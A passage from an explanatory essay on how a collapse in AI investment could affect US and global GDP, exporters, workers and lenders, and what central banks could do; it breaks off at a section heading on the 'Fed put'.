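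Early in 2026, Amazon planned to invest about $200 billion that year, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Together, these plans total about $500 billion, though some of the money goes abroad or pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

Official statistics have no separate entry for AI, so economists add up categories such as computers, software and research, which also include a lot of ordinary office equipment. In the first official estimate for July to September 2026, investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent, or about 8 percent in three months (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). Software investment grew at an annual rate of 9.6 percent, while housing investment shrank. Statisticians later raised their estimate of overall growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent,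 partly because business investment had been stronger than they first thought (东方财富网, 2026, *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3%*).

Estimates of AI's share of growth differ widely. Jason Furman calculated that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. In *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning research group, estimated that AI contributed only about 0.35 percentage points to growth in the same six months.

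Much of the gap comes from what each counted. Furman included all investment in those two categories. Bivens used a broader group, which added 0.76 points to growth, but subtracted the 0.4 points it had added in an average year from 2007 to 2019. Bivens's method seems better for judging how much growth a bust would remove, since companies bought computers before the AI boom and would still buy them afterward. The IMF's estimate for 2025 as a whole, about 0.5 points, is also much closer to his.

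### Why imports soften the blow

Statisticians calculate GDP as

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

Statisticians subtract imports because the other components of GDP, such as investment, already include goods from abroad. A data centre might cost $100 million, with $60 million spent on imported servers and $40 million on American builders, electricians and equipment. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $60 million, so GDP rises by $40 million. If the company cancels the project, GDP is only $40 million lower than it would have been.

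In *An AI Boom Reversal* (Econbrowser, 2026), Menzie Chinn found that imports of computers and chips offset much of what investment in computers and software adds to growth. If a dollar of imports has the same knock-on effects as a dollar of investment, he concluded, the end of the boom would be "close to a wash" for GDP. Three weeks later, revised figures showed that these imports subtracted about as much from growth as the investment added.

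Analysts at the Russian firm Euler estimated for Kommersant that AI equipment imports took about 1.5 percentage points off American growth in the third quarter. Without those imports, companies would also have invested less, so the economy would not have grown 1.5 points faster.

Imports probably don't offset AI investment completely. Chinn's investment measure leaves out data-centre construction, though he found that including construction up to 2025 wouldn't change the overall picture. His import measure includes chips and computers that have nothing to do with AI. Companies also seem to have stocked up before the tariffs, so summer imports may have been unusually high. Bivens guesses that a third or more of the equipment comes from abroad. The table shows how much the import share matters if AI investment of $1 trillion a year falls by 40 percent and GDP is $32 trillion.

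| Portion imported | Fall in imports | Direct fall in US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| One third | $133 billion | $267 billion (0.8%) |
| 60 percent | $240 billion | $160 billion (0.5%) |
| 90 percent | $360 billion | $40 billion (0.1%) |

These figures leave out knock-on effects. An electrician who loses work on a data centre spends less in local shops, which may then cut jobs too. Economists summarise such effects in a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 would increase the $160 billion loss in the middle row to $240 billion. Chinn suspects that multipliers are small for AI equipment, because American factories make few substitutes for imported equipment, but larger for data centres and power stations.

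In Bivens's figures, which end in 2025, data-centre construction was only 0.1 percent of GDP even after growing about 40 percent in a year. A halt in construction would therefore have little direct effect on the national economy, though it could badly hurt a county with several large sites.

A bust would also free up workers and materials. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) describes businesses that can't find construction workers because of the AI boom. Investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, and the price of computers and related equipment rose at a 13.1 percent annual rate in the third quarter of 2026. Furman made a rough guess in 2025 that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have let other industries replace about half of the growth it provided. After a sudden bust, other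 industries could take a long time to replace that growth, because a developer who has seen share prices collapse may not want to start building flats even if electricians are easy to find.

### The exporters

If AI investment collapsed, a fall in equipment imports would cushion American GDP but mean lost sales for the countries that export the equipment. South Korea's exports in September 2026 were more than 80 percent higher than a year earlier, and Japan's were up by a fifth, according to 凤凰网. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the IMF had raised its growth forecasts especially for hardware suppliers, including South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand.

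These exporters can't easily find other buyers, because the United States and China account for more than three quarters of net import demand for chips and other AI equipment (Kurtenbach 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). If Taiwan bore a third of the $240 billion fall in imports in the table, it would lose sales worth almost 9 percent of its roughly $900 billion GDP. Its income would fall by less, because Taiwanese firms import many of their parts and machines.

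Asian investors would probably suffer as well. The IMF found that richer Asian countries' stock markets react most strongly to movements in AI shares (葛, 2026, *IMF答一财：AI概念股若遭抛售恐殃及实体经济*). European markets react less, but European investors have bought a lot of shares in large American AI companies since 2022.

### The bust of 2000–02

After the dot-com crash, American companies' spending on computers, communications equipment and software fell by roughly 15 percent between 2000 and 2002, a drop worth almost 1 percent of GDP. Telecom firms cut back hardest, because they had laid far more cable than customers needed. The Canadian equipment maker Nortel cut around 60,000 jobs from a peak of about 95,000.

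The American recession was short and shallow. It lasted from March to November 2001, and GDP still grew by about 1 percent over the year. In the current revised figures, the downturn doesn't meet a common definition of a recession, which is two consecutive quarters of falling GDP.

The 2001 recession was much harder on workers than the GDP figures suggest. Employers cut about 2.7 million jobs between early 2001 and August 2003, and total employment didn't return to its earlier peak until early 2005. Unemployment rose from 4.3 percent when the recession began to 6.3 percent in June 2003, long after the recession had officially ended.

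The fall in technology investment was only one cause of the economy's weakness in the early 2000s. The attacks of 11 September 2001 and a series of accounting scandals also hurt the economy, and factories were losing jobs to foreign competition. The Federal Reserve softened the downturn by cutting its interest rate from 6.5 to 1.75 percent during 2001, and house building also helped by holding up well. Housing was already shrinking in 2026, so it's less likely to cushion an AI bust.

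Some of the damage fell on other countries, which is consistent with the import argument. American imports fell in 2001. Taiwan's exports fell by about 17 percent. Over the full year, Taiwan's economy shrank for the first time in decades, while the American economy grew.

### People who had joined the boom

*What Happened to Workers Who Joined the Last Tech Boom?* (Matray, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, describes an earlier generation of tech workers. Matray and Johan Hombert used French records because no comparable public American source tracks workers across jobs for as long. Around the peak of the boom, information and communication technology firms hired about a quarter of skilled workers starting their careers in France, up from 11 percent in 1994.

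Those who joined started on 8 percent more than similar workers elsewhere, but 15 years later they earned 7.7 percent less. If the gap changed at a steady rate, their total earnings over the 15 years roughly matched those of similar workers, then fell behind.

*Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation* (Hombert and Matray, 2026) concludes that the loss occurred because what these workers learned in their first jobs went out of date unusually fast, not because of the bust or simply because the boom had attracted weaker workers. Investors made the loss worse for the economy as a whole by putting disproportionate amounts of money into the firms whose workers' productivity would later decline most.

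American evidence is less gloomy for some of these workers. Hotchkiss, Pitts and Robertson (2005) followed workers in the state of Georgia through the boom and the early years of the bust. Those who left information technology for another industry generally took a large pay cut. Workers from IT services still did better than people who had never joined the sector, but those from IT manufacturing gained nothing from having worked in it. The study ended too early to detect a slow loss of skills like the one in France.

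If the French result holds for AI, a young engineer could end up earning less even if AI shares never crash. The loss might be larger if AI keeps improving quickly, because today's methods would go out of date sooner.

### What forecasters expect

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (October 2026) includes a bust scenario in which AI disappoints, investors lose confidence, and companies cut their investment. The IMF stressed that this was not a forecast.

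News reports give conflicting figures for the IMF's result. 葛 reports that by 2028 global GDP would fall by up to 0.4 points, investment by up to 1.3 and consumption by up to 0.6. 中财网's *IMF预警AI泡沫破裂风险 全球增长前景蒙上阴影* (2026) puts the loss at 1.1 percent of global GDP and 1.8 percent of American output. 凤凰网, retelling a Wall Street Journal article, reports that global growth in 2028 would be up to 1.3 points lower.

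The smallest of these figures, 0.4 percent, doesn't fit well with the falls in consumption and investment given beside it. Exports and imports cancel out globally, household consumption is over half of world GDP, and investment is about a quarter, so a 0.6 percent fall in consumption and a 1.3 percent fall in investment would lower world GDP by nearly 0.7 percent. A global loss of around 1 percent therefore looks more likely. Kurtenbach reports that the IMF expects the United States to grow by 2.3 percent in both 2026 and 2027, so the American figure would mean losing most of a year's growth.

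Bivens considers a fall of about a quarter in share prices relative to profits. He estimates that households would lose $10 trillion and cut their spending by $200 billion, or 0.65 percent of GDP. When he includes the loss of the extra AI investment and rounds up "aggressively", the total comes close to 1 percent of GDP. He thinks that might be nearly enough to cause a recession if it happened quickly. He puts household share wealth at $40 trillion, well below the roughly $60 trillion of late 2026. At the higher figure, the same fall would cut spending by $300 billion.

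Baker considers a much larger crash, in which share prices fall back to their historical average relative to profits. He estimates that the market would lose about $40 trillion. For losses of $30 trillion to $40 trillion, he expects households to cut spending by $900 billion to $1.2 trillion a year and data-centre investment to slow "to a trickle". If only the roughly three quarters of the market that households own is counted, the spending cut would be $675 billion to $900 billion a year, which is still 2 to 3 percent of GDP, not including any lost investment.

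Gita Gopinath, formerly the IMF's second-in-command, wrote in The Economist in 2025 that a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust would cost American households more than $20 trillion. She estimated that this would cut GDP growth by about 2 percentage points, before counting any fall in investment. In Econbrowser's *What If?*, Chinn considered a smaller fall of 26 percent in the $51 trillion of shares and funds that households hold. He estimated that they would lose $13.3 trillion and reduce their consumption by 1.9 to 3 percent, spread over several years.

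| Forecast | Fall in shares | AI investment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF scenario | Steep, but size not reported | Companies cut back, size not reported | World GDP about 1% lower by 2028, by most accounts |
| Bivens | 25% | Extra investment ends | Loss near 1% of US GDP |
| Chinn, November 2026 | $3 trillion, about 4% | Imports offset most of the fall | US growth slows but stays positive |
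| Chinn on a dot-com-sized fall | 26% | Left out | US consumption 1.9–3% lower over several years |
| Gopinath | Similar to the dot-com bust | Left out | US growth about 2 points lower |
| Baker | 38–50% | Nearly stops | "Huge gap in demand" |

Furman and Paul Krugman have said more about how much growth depends on AI than about how severe a bust would be. Krugman argued in 2025 that AI spending was hiding the damage from tariffs, which suggests that the rest of the economy might be too weak to sustain growth if that spending fell. But Furman thinks households spend only about 1 cent per dollar of stock wealth, which suggests a milder downturn.

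Forecasters disagree mostly because they assume different falls in share prices. How quickly the economic damage occurs also matters a great deal, as a rough calculation for a 30 percent fall shows. Such a fall would probably lower households' yearly spending by $180 billion to $540 billion. Adding $160 billion for lost AI investment and applying a multiplier of 1.5 gives a total loss of 1.6 to 3.3 percent of GDP. If the economy would otherwise have grown 2.3 percent a year and the loss were spread over two years, growth would slow to between 0.7 and 1.5 percent a year. If the whole loss came in one year, GDP would end that year between 1 percent lower and 0.7 percent higher.

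This calculation leaves out fear, which could lead people to put off large purchases, as it did after 1929. Chinn found that growth would stay positive, but he left the question open because a disorderly fall in markets would make people more uncertain and lower demand further.

### Stalled progress, scarce finance and lost jobs

If AI progress stalled, companies would have less reason to build ever larger data centres for training new models, though they would still need computers to run existing ones. The biggest loss would come later, from slower growth. *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (Georgieva, 2026), by the head of the IMF, estimates that AI could add about half a percentage point a year to world growth over the next decade. Without that boost, world output would be about 5 percent lower after ten years. That is several times the loss in the IMF's bust scenario, but it would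 arrive too slowly to count as a recession.

A loss of financing alone could cut investment faster but for a shorter time. The projects would still be worth building, and companies with large profits could take over half-finished sites at a discount. Bivens found that AI companies were paying for most of their investment out of profits at the end of 2025, but they have borrowed much more since then, so they are now less protected against a loss of financing. Telecom companies in 2001 were worse off because they had run out of customers as well as money.

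AI could also keep improving while profits disappoint and workers lose their jobs, and share prices can fall under those conditions. Baker notes that an index of Chinese AI and technology shares fell 40 percent in 2026 even as Chinese AI gained global market share. Those companies were worth only $1.2 trillion before the crash, so their fall is weak evidence of how an American crash would affect the economy.

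In that case GDP might keep growing while employment fell. Workers who lose their jobs cut their spending almost at once, whereas customers who save money on cheaper services may take a while to spend it elsewhere. Bivens is not very worried about this, because faster productivity growth in the late 1990s was good for American workers. His evidence ends in 2025, though, and AI systems can now do much more of people's work. Georgieva sees no apparent effect on the job market as a whole so far, but she cites IMF research on Asia and the Pacific in which demand for workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had already dropped by about 10 percent.

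## When does a share crash become a financial crisis?

A share crash becomes a financial crisis when the losses reach lenders that have borrowed heavily themselves, and those lenders stop lending even to sound borrowers. Published figures showed no sign of this by late November 2026. Investors were charging the weakest AI companies very high interest, but the banks had plenty of capital, the money from their owners that absorbs losses first. AI debt is a worry because it has grown very fast and outsiders can't see who would bear the losses.

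The depth of a share crash is a poor guide to how much damage follows. The crash of 2000–02 was almost as deep as that of 2007–09, but unemployment peaked at 6.3 percent after the first and 10 percent after the second. Part of the difference is that house prices rose during the first crash and fell during the second. Losses in the second crash also hit financial firms that had very little money of their own.

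### How losses at lenders spread

Furman (2026) recalls in *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* that many people worried in 2006 that houses cost too much, but hardly anyone worried about the securities that banks had built out of mortgages. Rating agencies gave these securities their top grade, AAA, and financial firms used them as collateral for overnight loans. Furman thinks that without the securities, the end of the housing boom would have hurt builders badly but wouldn't have caused a financial crisis.

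The firms that held the risky assets had borrowed so much that their leverage was 30 to 40 times or more. If a firm's assets are worth L times its own money, a loss of 1/L on those assets wipes it out. It may have to start selling long before that. To bring its leverage back to L after losing a fraction x of its assets, it must sell

x × (L − 1)

of what it originally held. This is the formula for leveraged share funds again, applied to a lender. The table compares a firm of 2007 with a business development company, a fund that lends mostly to smaller firms. Furman puts the typical debt of such funds at about one dollar for every dollar of their own money.

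| | Firm in 2007 (L = 30) | Business development company (L = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on assets that wipes it out | 3.3% | 50% |
| Assets it must sell after a 1% loss | 29% | 1% |

The firms of 2007 also had to renew much of their borrowing every day, while their assets were loans that ran for years. If lenders lost confidence, the firms could not wait for prices to recover. Business development companies mostly borrow for longer.

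Banks can spread the damage to people who never owned the bad asset. Suppose a bank must hold $1 of capital for every $10 of loans and holds no more than that. If it loses $1 billion, it has to raise new capital or reduce its lending by $10 billion. A healthy bakery may then be unable to get a loan for an oven.

### How much AI companies owe

The Federal Reserve's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* includes its first section on borrowing for data centres. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the main figures. By October, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in 2026, about five times the total for all of 2023. This borrowing made up about 31 percent of all debt issued by non-financial companies with good credit ratings, up from less than 6 percent in 2023.

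AI companies and data-centre owners had more than $1.1 trillion of debt outstanding in public markets. That figure excludes private credit, which the Federal Reserve couldn't measure well.

Seven companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle) owe roughly $800 billion on their own balance sheets. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) puts their debt above that level by mid-year, but Lichtenberg quotes Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, as expecting it to pass $800 billion before the end of December.

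The same seven companies have made commitments far larger than their debts. They have signed over $1 trillion of leases that haven't started yet. They have also taken on more than $2 trillion in take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. A take-or-pay contract requires a company to pay for computing power or electricity even if it doesn't use it. A residual value guarantee requires a company to cover the shortfall if a building or a batch of chips is worth less than an agreed amount at a later date.

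The $3 trillion figure overstates how much extra debt these promises create, partly because the Federal Reserve added up future payments without discounting them. A company that promises to pay $1 billion a year for 15 years counts as owing $15 billion, but at 6 percent interest those payments are worth about $9.7 billion today. A guarantee may also never cost anything, and companies will want much of the computing power they have promised to buy. But if demand for AI disappoints, they will have to pay for computing they don't need while more of the guarantees fall due.

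The ECB counted even more, over $4 trillion, according to *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The totals probably differ because the two central banks counted different companies or commitments. By either count, the commitments are several times the seven companies' recorded debts.

### From one data centre to a saver

A large technology company can use a data centre without borrowing the money to build it. It sets up a joint venture, or has a developer set up a separate company, to own the building and take on the debt. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Tap Private Credit to Fuel AI Growth* describes such arrangements, and Insurance Journal (2026) names Meta as one of the firms that made them popular. The joint venture behind Meta's Hyperion data centre paid 2¼ percentage points more on its bonds than the US government, according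 to Furman.

A hypothetical example shows where the losses could fall. A new company is set up to build a $10 billion data centre. Its owners invest $2 billion, and it borrows the other $8 billion. Of that debt, $6 billion is safer because it has first claim on any money, and $2 billion is riskier and pays more interest. The lenders agree because a technology company has signed a long lease and will pay rent.

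A business development company buys $100 million of the riskier debt. It has $1 billion of assets, half of them paid for with a bank loan. A retired teacher owns $10,000 of its shares.

Suppose the technology company then uses an exit clause to end its lease, and the data centre sells for only $7 billion. The owners lose their whole $2 billion. The riskier lenders lose half their money, while the safer lenders get everything back. The fund loses $50 million, which cuts its own capital from $500 million to $450 million. The teacher's stake is now worth $9,000, and the bank hasn't lost anything.

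If the technology company had guaranteed that the data centre would be worth at least $8 billion, it would pay the $1 billion shortfall and none of the lenders would lose money. Its shareholders, who include most people with an index fund, would bear the loss instead.

But if the fund has put all its money into loans like this one, a 50 percent loss on its $1 billion of assets wipes out its $500 million of capital, and the bank would bear any further loss. So the fund's safety depends on how varied its loans are as well as how much it has borrowed.

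The holders of the riskier debt also include life insurers, high-yield bond funds (which buy the bonds of companies with weak credit) and other private lenders. A life insurer owes its customers fixed amounts, so its own capital absorbs losses first, and policyholders are at risk only if that runs out. In a speech on 10 November, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top official for bank supervision, also listed pension funds and mutual funds among the institutions with some exposure, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026). Workers whose pensions depend on investment returns bear the loss directly, while those with guaranteed pensions are affected only if both the fund and the employer run short.

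Eren, Krohn and Todorov (2026), in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, call this kind of financing "shadow borrowing" because it works like debt but mostly stays off the technology companies' balance sheets. Their paper, written for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, describes three ways this borrowing could spread a shock. The company that owns the data centre may have to replace its loan when lenders are nervous. Private lenders may all pull back at once. Guarantees may also suddenly fall due, and the guarantor would then have to pay for a commitment that had been off its balance sheet.

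### When suppliers finance their customers

Some of the money that AI companies spend comes from their suppliers. In circular financing, a big owner of data centres buys a stake in an AI developer, which commits to buying computing power from that owner for years (Fortune, 2026, reporting on the BIS annual report). If the owner invests $10 billion and the developer spends it all on the owner's computing power, the owner books $10 billion of sales even though no one outside the two companies has paid for AI.

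Circular financing can be a sensible way to fund a young company that will later have many paying customers, but it makes sales a poor measure of demand. The ECB also warned in November that it makes real demand hard to judge.

According to 第一财经, chip makers also often guarantee the future value of the chips that smaller companies offer as collateral for loans. Suppose a company borrows against $1 billion of chips, and the chip maker guarantees that they will be worth at least $400 million in three years. If the company then fails and the chips sell for only $150 million, the chip maker owes the lenders $250 million.

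Used chips are most likely to be cheap when there are too many of them, which is probably also when the manufacturer is selling fewer new ones. It would then have to pay on its guarantees just as its profits were falling. This had not happened by autumn 2026, when rents for old AI chips were reportedly still rising.

Lenders that accept AI chips as collateral could lose money even if AI keeps getting better. If much faster chips come out, companies may no longer want the old ones, and the collateral would lose value. A stall in AI progress could help or hurt these lenders. Companies might keep their chips longer because nothing better is available, but they might also need far fewer of them.

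The BIS also warned that companies may have pledged the same asset to more than one lender. If two lenders each lend $80 million against the same $100 million of equipment, each thinks its loan is well covered. If the borrower defaults, they share $100 million and together lose $60 million. Poor disclosure makes it hard to know how common this is.

Many of these companies could lose revenue at the same time because they are one another's customers, lenders and shareholders. For example, Oracle is borrowing heavily to build data centres for OpenAI, so the news on 4 December that OpenAI had missed its revenue target should worry Oracle's lenders as well as OpenAI's shareholders. A bank that lends to both a chip maker and a data-centre developer may be less diversified than its managers think.

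### What the official warnings describe

The ECB's November warning is mainly about funds and other non-bank lenders. The ECB judged that euro-area banks had no material direct exposure to a fall in AI-related assets but could lose money through their close links with these institutions. According to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026), the trigger could be trouble with financing, or competition from cheaper AI models that makes investors doubt the high profits they expect. Such competition could arise because AI is improving.

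Debt would spread the losses beyond shareholders. Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) reported that American technology companies have been selling bonds in euros to help pay for data centres, so European investors can lose money on AI without owning American shares. *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* (Colliander, 2026) summarises the ECB's concern as a fall in technology shares that spreads to the credit market and to funds. Long-term government bond yields had also reached their highest level in two decades, so banks and funds could be losing money on government bonds at the same time.

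Lagarde (2026), the ECB's president, told two members of the European Parliament on 6 November that European investors had so far absorbed the new bonds smoothly. The bonds had raised the technology companies' own borrowing costs but had only small and temporary effects on similar companies. Lagarde added that AI companies would probably sell many more bonds in the coming years, with effects that were hard to predict.

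Barr of the Federal Reserve was mainly concerned about secrecy. In a speech in Milan on 16 November, he said that complex financing can make a sell-off worse, "as it is hard to know where risk resides". An investor who can't tell which of ten funds holds the bad loans may pull out of all ten. The nine sound funds would then have to sell assets or limit withdrawals.

Bowman described a slower chain of events. AI companies don't yet earn enough to run their current models and data centres while developing new ones. If that continues, their shares could fall and their borrowing costs rise, and they might then cut investment. Bowman called this a risk, not a prediction, and thought most of the exposed institutions had enough capital and stable funding. The International Monetary Fund's bust scenario from October is much the same.

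Officials have become more worried over the year. In January, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) judged the risks to financial stability "moderate" in *Financing the AI boom*, another BIS paper. By June, the way companies were financing AI had become a central concern in the BIS annual report. In September and October, the New York Fed asked 23 people at banks, brokers and investment firms about the main risks to the financial system, and 20 of them named AI. In the spring, 10 out of 20 had named it.

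### Reasons for calm

The strength of the banks is the best reason to expect a milder outcome than in 2008. Their capital is near a record high. The largest American banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to AI finance, but that includes loans to very profitable technology companies and to electricity suppliers. If borrowers defaulted on a tenth of it and the banks recovered half of that money, the banks would lose about $50 billion. American banks earned roughly $270 billion in 2024, so they could probably absorb such a loss from one year's profits.

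One weakness is that the banks still had large unrecognised losses on fixed-rate bonds and loans, according to 第一财经, and these losses grow when long-term rates rise. A bank can usually hold such a bond until it is repaid in full, but if it has to sell early to repay depositors, it must take the loss.

Households owe much less relative to GDP than they did before the last crisis. Furman puts their debt at 66 percent, down from about 98 percent at its 2008 peak, and their debt payments at 11 percent of income, down from 16 percent. Most homeowners also owe far less than their house is worth. More people than usual are behind on their car loans, but car loans are a much smaller market than mortgages.

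The largest technology companies also earn a lot. *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (The Star, August 2026) reported that John Williams, president of the New York Fed, was not very worried because the companies managing the borrowing had high earnings. In the same article, Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo noted that data-centre investment was still less than half the size of the housing boom, which had peaked at 6.6 percent of GDP.

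In 2024, the five biggest AI spenders used about half the cash from their businesses for capital investment. Over the latest four quarters, they used 95 percent. That left $5 of every $100 for dividends, share purchases and stakes in other companies, which helps explain why they now borrow about a third of what they invest. If their cash flow fell by a fifth, they would be $15 short for every $100 they now bring in, whereas the same fall in 2024 would have left them with $30. They could cut investment to protect themselves, but their suppliers and the suppliers' lenders would then lose income.

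Furman's most unusual argument is that the widespread nervousness is reassuring. Lenders who know a loan is risky charge more for it and don't treat it as cash. Nobody treats CoreWeave's bonds as being as safe as a bank deposit, for example.

This argument has two problems. First, investors seem nervous mainly about the weakest AI companies. In October, the gap between the interest rates paid by companies in general and by the government was still below its long-run median, so most lenders weren't charging extra for the risk of a wider crisis. Second, people can say they are worried without acting on it, like the fund managers who saw a bubble in late 2025 but stayed invested.

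Furman's comparison of leverage also omits the debts of the data centres that business development companies lend to. These companies have borrowed only about as much as their own capital. But in the invented example, a 30 percent fall in the data centre's value caused a 50 percent loss on its riskier debt, enough to wipe out a fund with that much leverage that held nothing else. Some lenders are also less cautious. Leverage among life insurers was high by historical standards, according to 第一财经.

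Even so, a repeat of 2008 looks unlikely. The riskier AI debt is a much smaller part of the financial system than mortgages were, and less of it seems to depend on overnight loans. Furman accepts that the danger is growing as companies borrow more.

### Signs that losses are turning into a credit crisis

The price of insurance against default gives a rough idea of how likely investors think a default is. If lenders would recover a fraction R of their money,

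yearly chance of default ≈ yearly cost of insurance / (1 − R)

Traders often assume that R is 40 percent. The table applies the formula to Furman's figures, using the extra interest on Hyperion's bonds in place of an insurance price.

| Borrower | Yearly cost | Implied yearly chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperion joint venture | 2.25% | about 4% |
| Oracle | 3% | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 12% | 20% |

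The true chances are probably lower, because investors also want to be paid for bearing the risk. The change is more informative than the level. Insurance on Oracle's debt costs about four times what it did a year earlier, which is a big change for a company of its size. CoreWeave's bonds pay 9.6 percent on their face value, but buyers in late November demanded a yield of about 15 percent. At that yield, a bond with five years left sells for about 82 cents on the dollar, so someone who bought it when it was new has lost 18 percent.

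Trouble at CoreWeave alone wouldn't amount to a credit crisis. It would be much more worrying if companies unrelated to AI suddenly had to pay far more to borrow, or couldn't borrow at all. The Federal Reserve's figures show little sign of this. The extra interest that weaker companies paid rose only slightly, but the figures end on 28 October, before the worst weeks for shares.

Limits on withdrawals, like those at some business development companies in autumn 2026, are harder to interpret, because they can be a sensible precaution. The situation would look more like a crisis if the limits spread to funds that hold ordinary company bonds, or if banks stopped renewing their loans to the funds.

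Defaults usually come later, because a struggling company can first spend its cash or persuade its lenders to wait. Lenders can also let a borrower add unpaid interest to the loan, which postpones a default without improving the borrower's finances. A rise in such deals would be an early warning, and so would a large technology company having to pay on its guarantees. If a big bank or life insurer then reported heavy losses and cut its lending to ordinary businesses, the crisis would have spread well beyond AI.

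## What can central banks and governments do?

Central banks can interrupt the forced selling that deepens a crash, and governments can replace some of the income people lose in a recession. Neither can make investors expect more from AI. Cutting interest rates to help would also have been harder than usual for the Federal Reserve in late 2026, because inflation was well above its 2 percent target and the Fed had just begun raising rates.

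### Trading halts

American exchanges stop trading in all shares when the S&P 500 falls far enough below the previous day's close. According to JD Supra, a legal news service, a fall of 7 or 13 percent pauses trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes at or after 3:25 p.m., and a fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day. After the close of 7,297 on 4 December 2026, the index would have had to fall to about 6,786 on the next trading day to cause a pause, and to about 5,838 to end trading for the day.

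The count restarts every morning, so the rule limits how fast the market can fall but not how far. Five daily losses of 6.9 percent would cut the index by 30 percent without triggering a halt. The largest daily loss of autumn 2026, 4.4 percent, was well below the lowest threshold.

US exchanges adopted trading halts after 19 October 1987, when the S&P 500 lost a fifth of its value in a day. A halt gives investors time to find cash for a margin call and lets possible buyers check whether there is any real news. But it could make a fall worse if traders rush to sell before trading stops.

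*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, explains why a rule that halts trading after a sharp fall might make the fall worse. In the paper's model, optimistic investors borrow from pessimistic ones to buy more shares. An optimist who still owes money when trading stops can't sell if bad news arrives during the halt, and could lose everything. So optimists sell shares to repay their loans before the halt, and pessimists will buy them only at a low price. Because everyone can foresee that low price, the rule generally lowers prices even before a halt is close, according to MIT Sloan. Prices also swing more, and a halt becomes more likely as the market nears the threshold, which economists call the magnet effect.

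Trading halts may have sped up selling in China in January 2016, when its exchanges introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5 percent fall and a full closure after 7 percent. On 4 January, the market reached the second threshold about seven minutes after the pause ended. Three days later it took a minute or two, and the regulator dropped the rule that night. The two thresholds were only 2 percentage points apart, compared with 6 in the United States, so anyone still holding shares after the pause had good reason to sell quickly.

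Evidence from the United States is more reassuring. Exchanges halted trading four times between 9 and 18 March 2020, according to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges found that traders held back just before the halts and that selling pressure eased afterwards. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices were more volatile just after trading resumed, but that investors also bought more of the hardest-hit shares. The exchanges' own review, *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), concluded that the halts had worked as intended.

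Exchanges have an interest in defending their own rules, though, and March 2020 is a poor test of the magnet effect. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, so traders had hardly any time to rush to sell before trading stopped.

South Korea used halts far more often in 2026. On 6 November, three minutes after opening, its exchange stopped trading for 20 minutes because the main index had fallen more than 8 percent. It was the tenth such halt of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). Soon after trading resumed, the exchange also restricted computerised selling, as Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026) reported.

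On 23 November the exchange had to restrict selling again as the KOSPI fell another 5 percent that morning, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). The index was then more than 14 percent below its level during the 6 November halt. A pause can help traders who are short of cash, but it doesn't address weaker demand for Korean memory chips.

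### Emergency lending and bond purchases

A crash can leave a sound firm short of cash for a few hours. Suppose a broker's clients have lost $100 million on futures and gained $100 million on shares. The broker must pay the futures exchange in the morning but doesn't receive the gains until the evening. If frightened banks refuse to lend for the day, the broker has to sell assets.

Before trading began on 20 October 1987, the day after the stock market crash, the Federal Reserve publicly promised to supply the financial system with cash. It bought government bonds, which put money into the banks, and its officials urged those banks to keep lending to brokers. Mark Carlson's *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (2007), written for the Federal Reserve, reports that the ten largest New York banks nearly doubled their lending to securities firms that week. The S&P 500 reached its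 low in December, less than 1 percent below its close on the day of the crash.

In March 2020 even American government bonds became hard to sell, because so many investors wanted cash at once. The Federal Reserve cut its interest rate almost to zero and bought roughly $1.4 trillion of government bonds between mid-March and the end of April. On 23 March it announced that it would buy company bonds, for the first time. Companies almost immediately found it easier to borrow, although the purchases didn't start until May and came to only about $14 billion.

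Shares reached their low on the day of that announcement. Two days later, Congress agreed on a rescue package of about $2 trillion, so it's hard to say how much of the recovery the central bank caused.

If lower expectations for AI cause a market fall, emergency lending could prevent only the part caused by forced selling. For example, if bad news about AI profits lowers prices by 5 percent and forced sales double the loss to 10 percent, lending to investors who would otherwise have to sell might prevent the additional loss. The initial 5 percent fall would remain because investors would still expect lower profits.

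A government that wanted to go further could buy shares. Hong Kong's government spent about $15 billion on shares in August 1998 and later sold them at a profit, and Japan's central bank bought funds that hold shares for more than a decade. American law doesn't give the Federal Reserve that power. Buying shares after investors lower their forecasts for AI would also expose taxpayers to losses if the lower forecasts turned out to be right.

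### The "Fed put"
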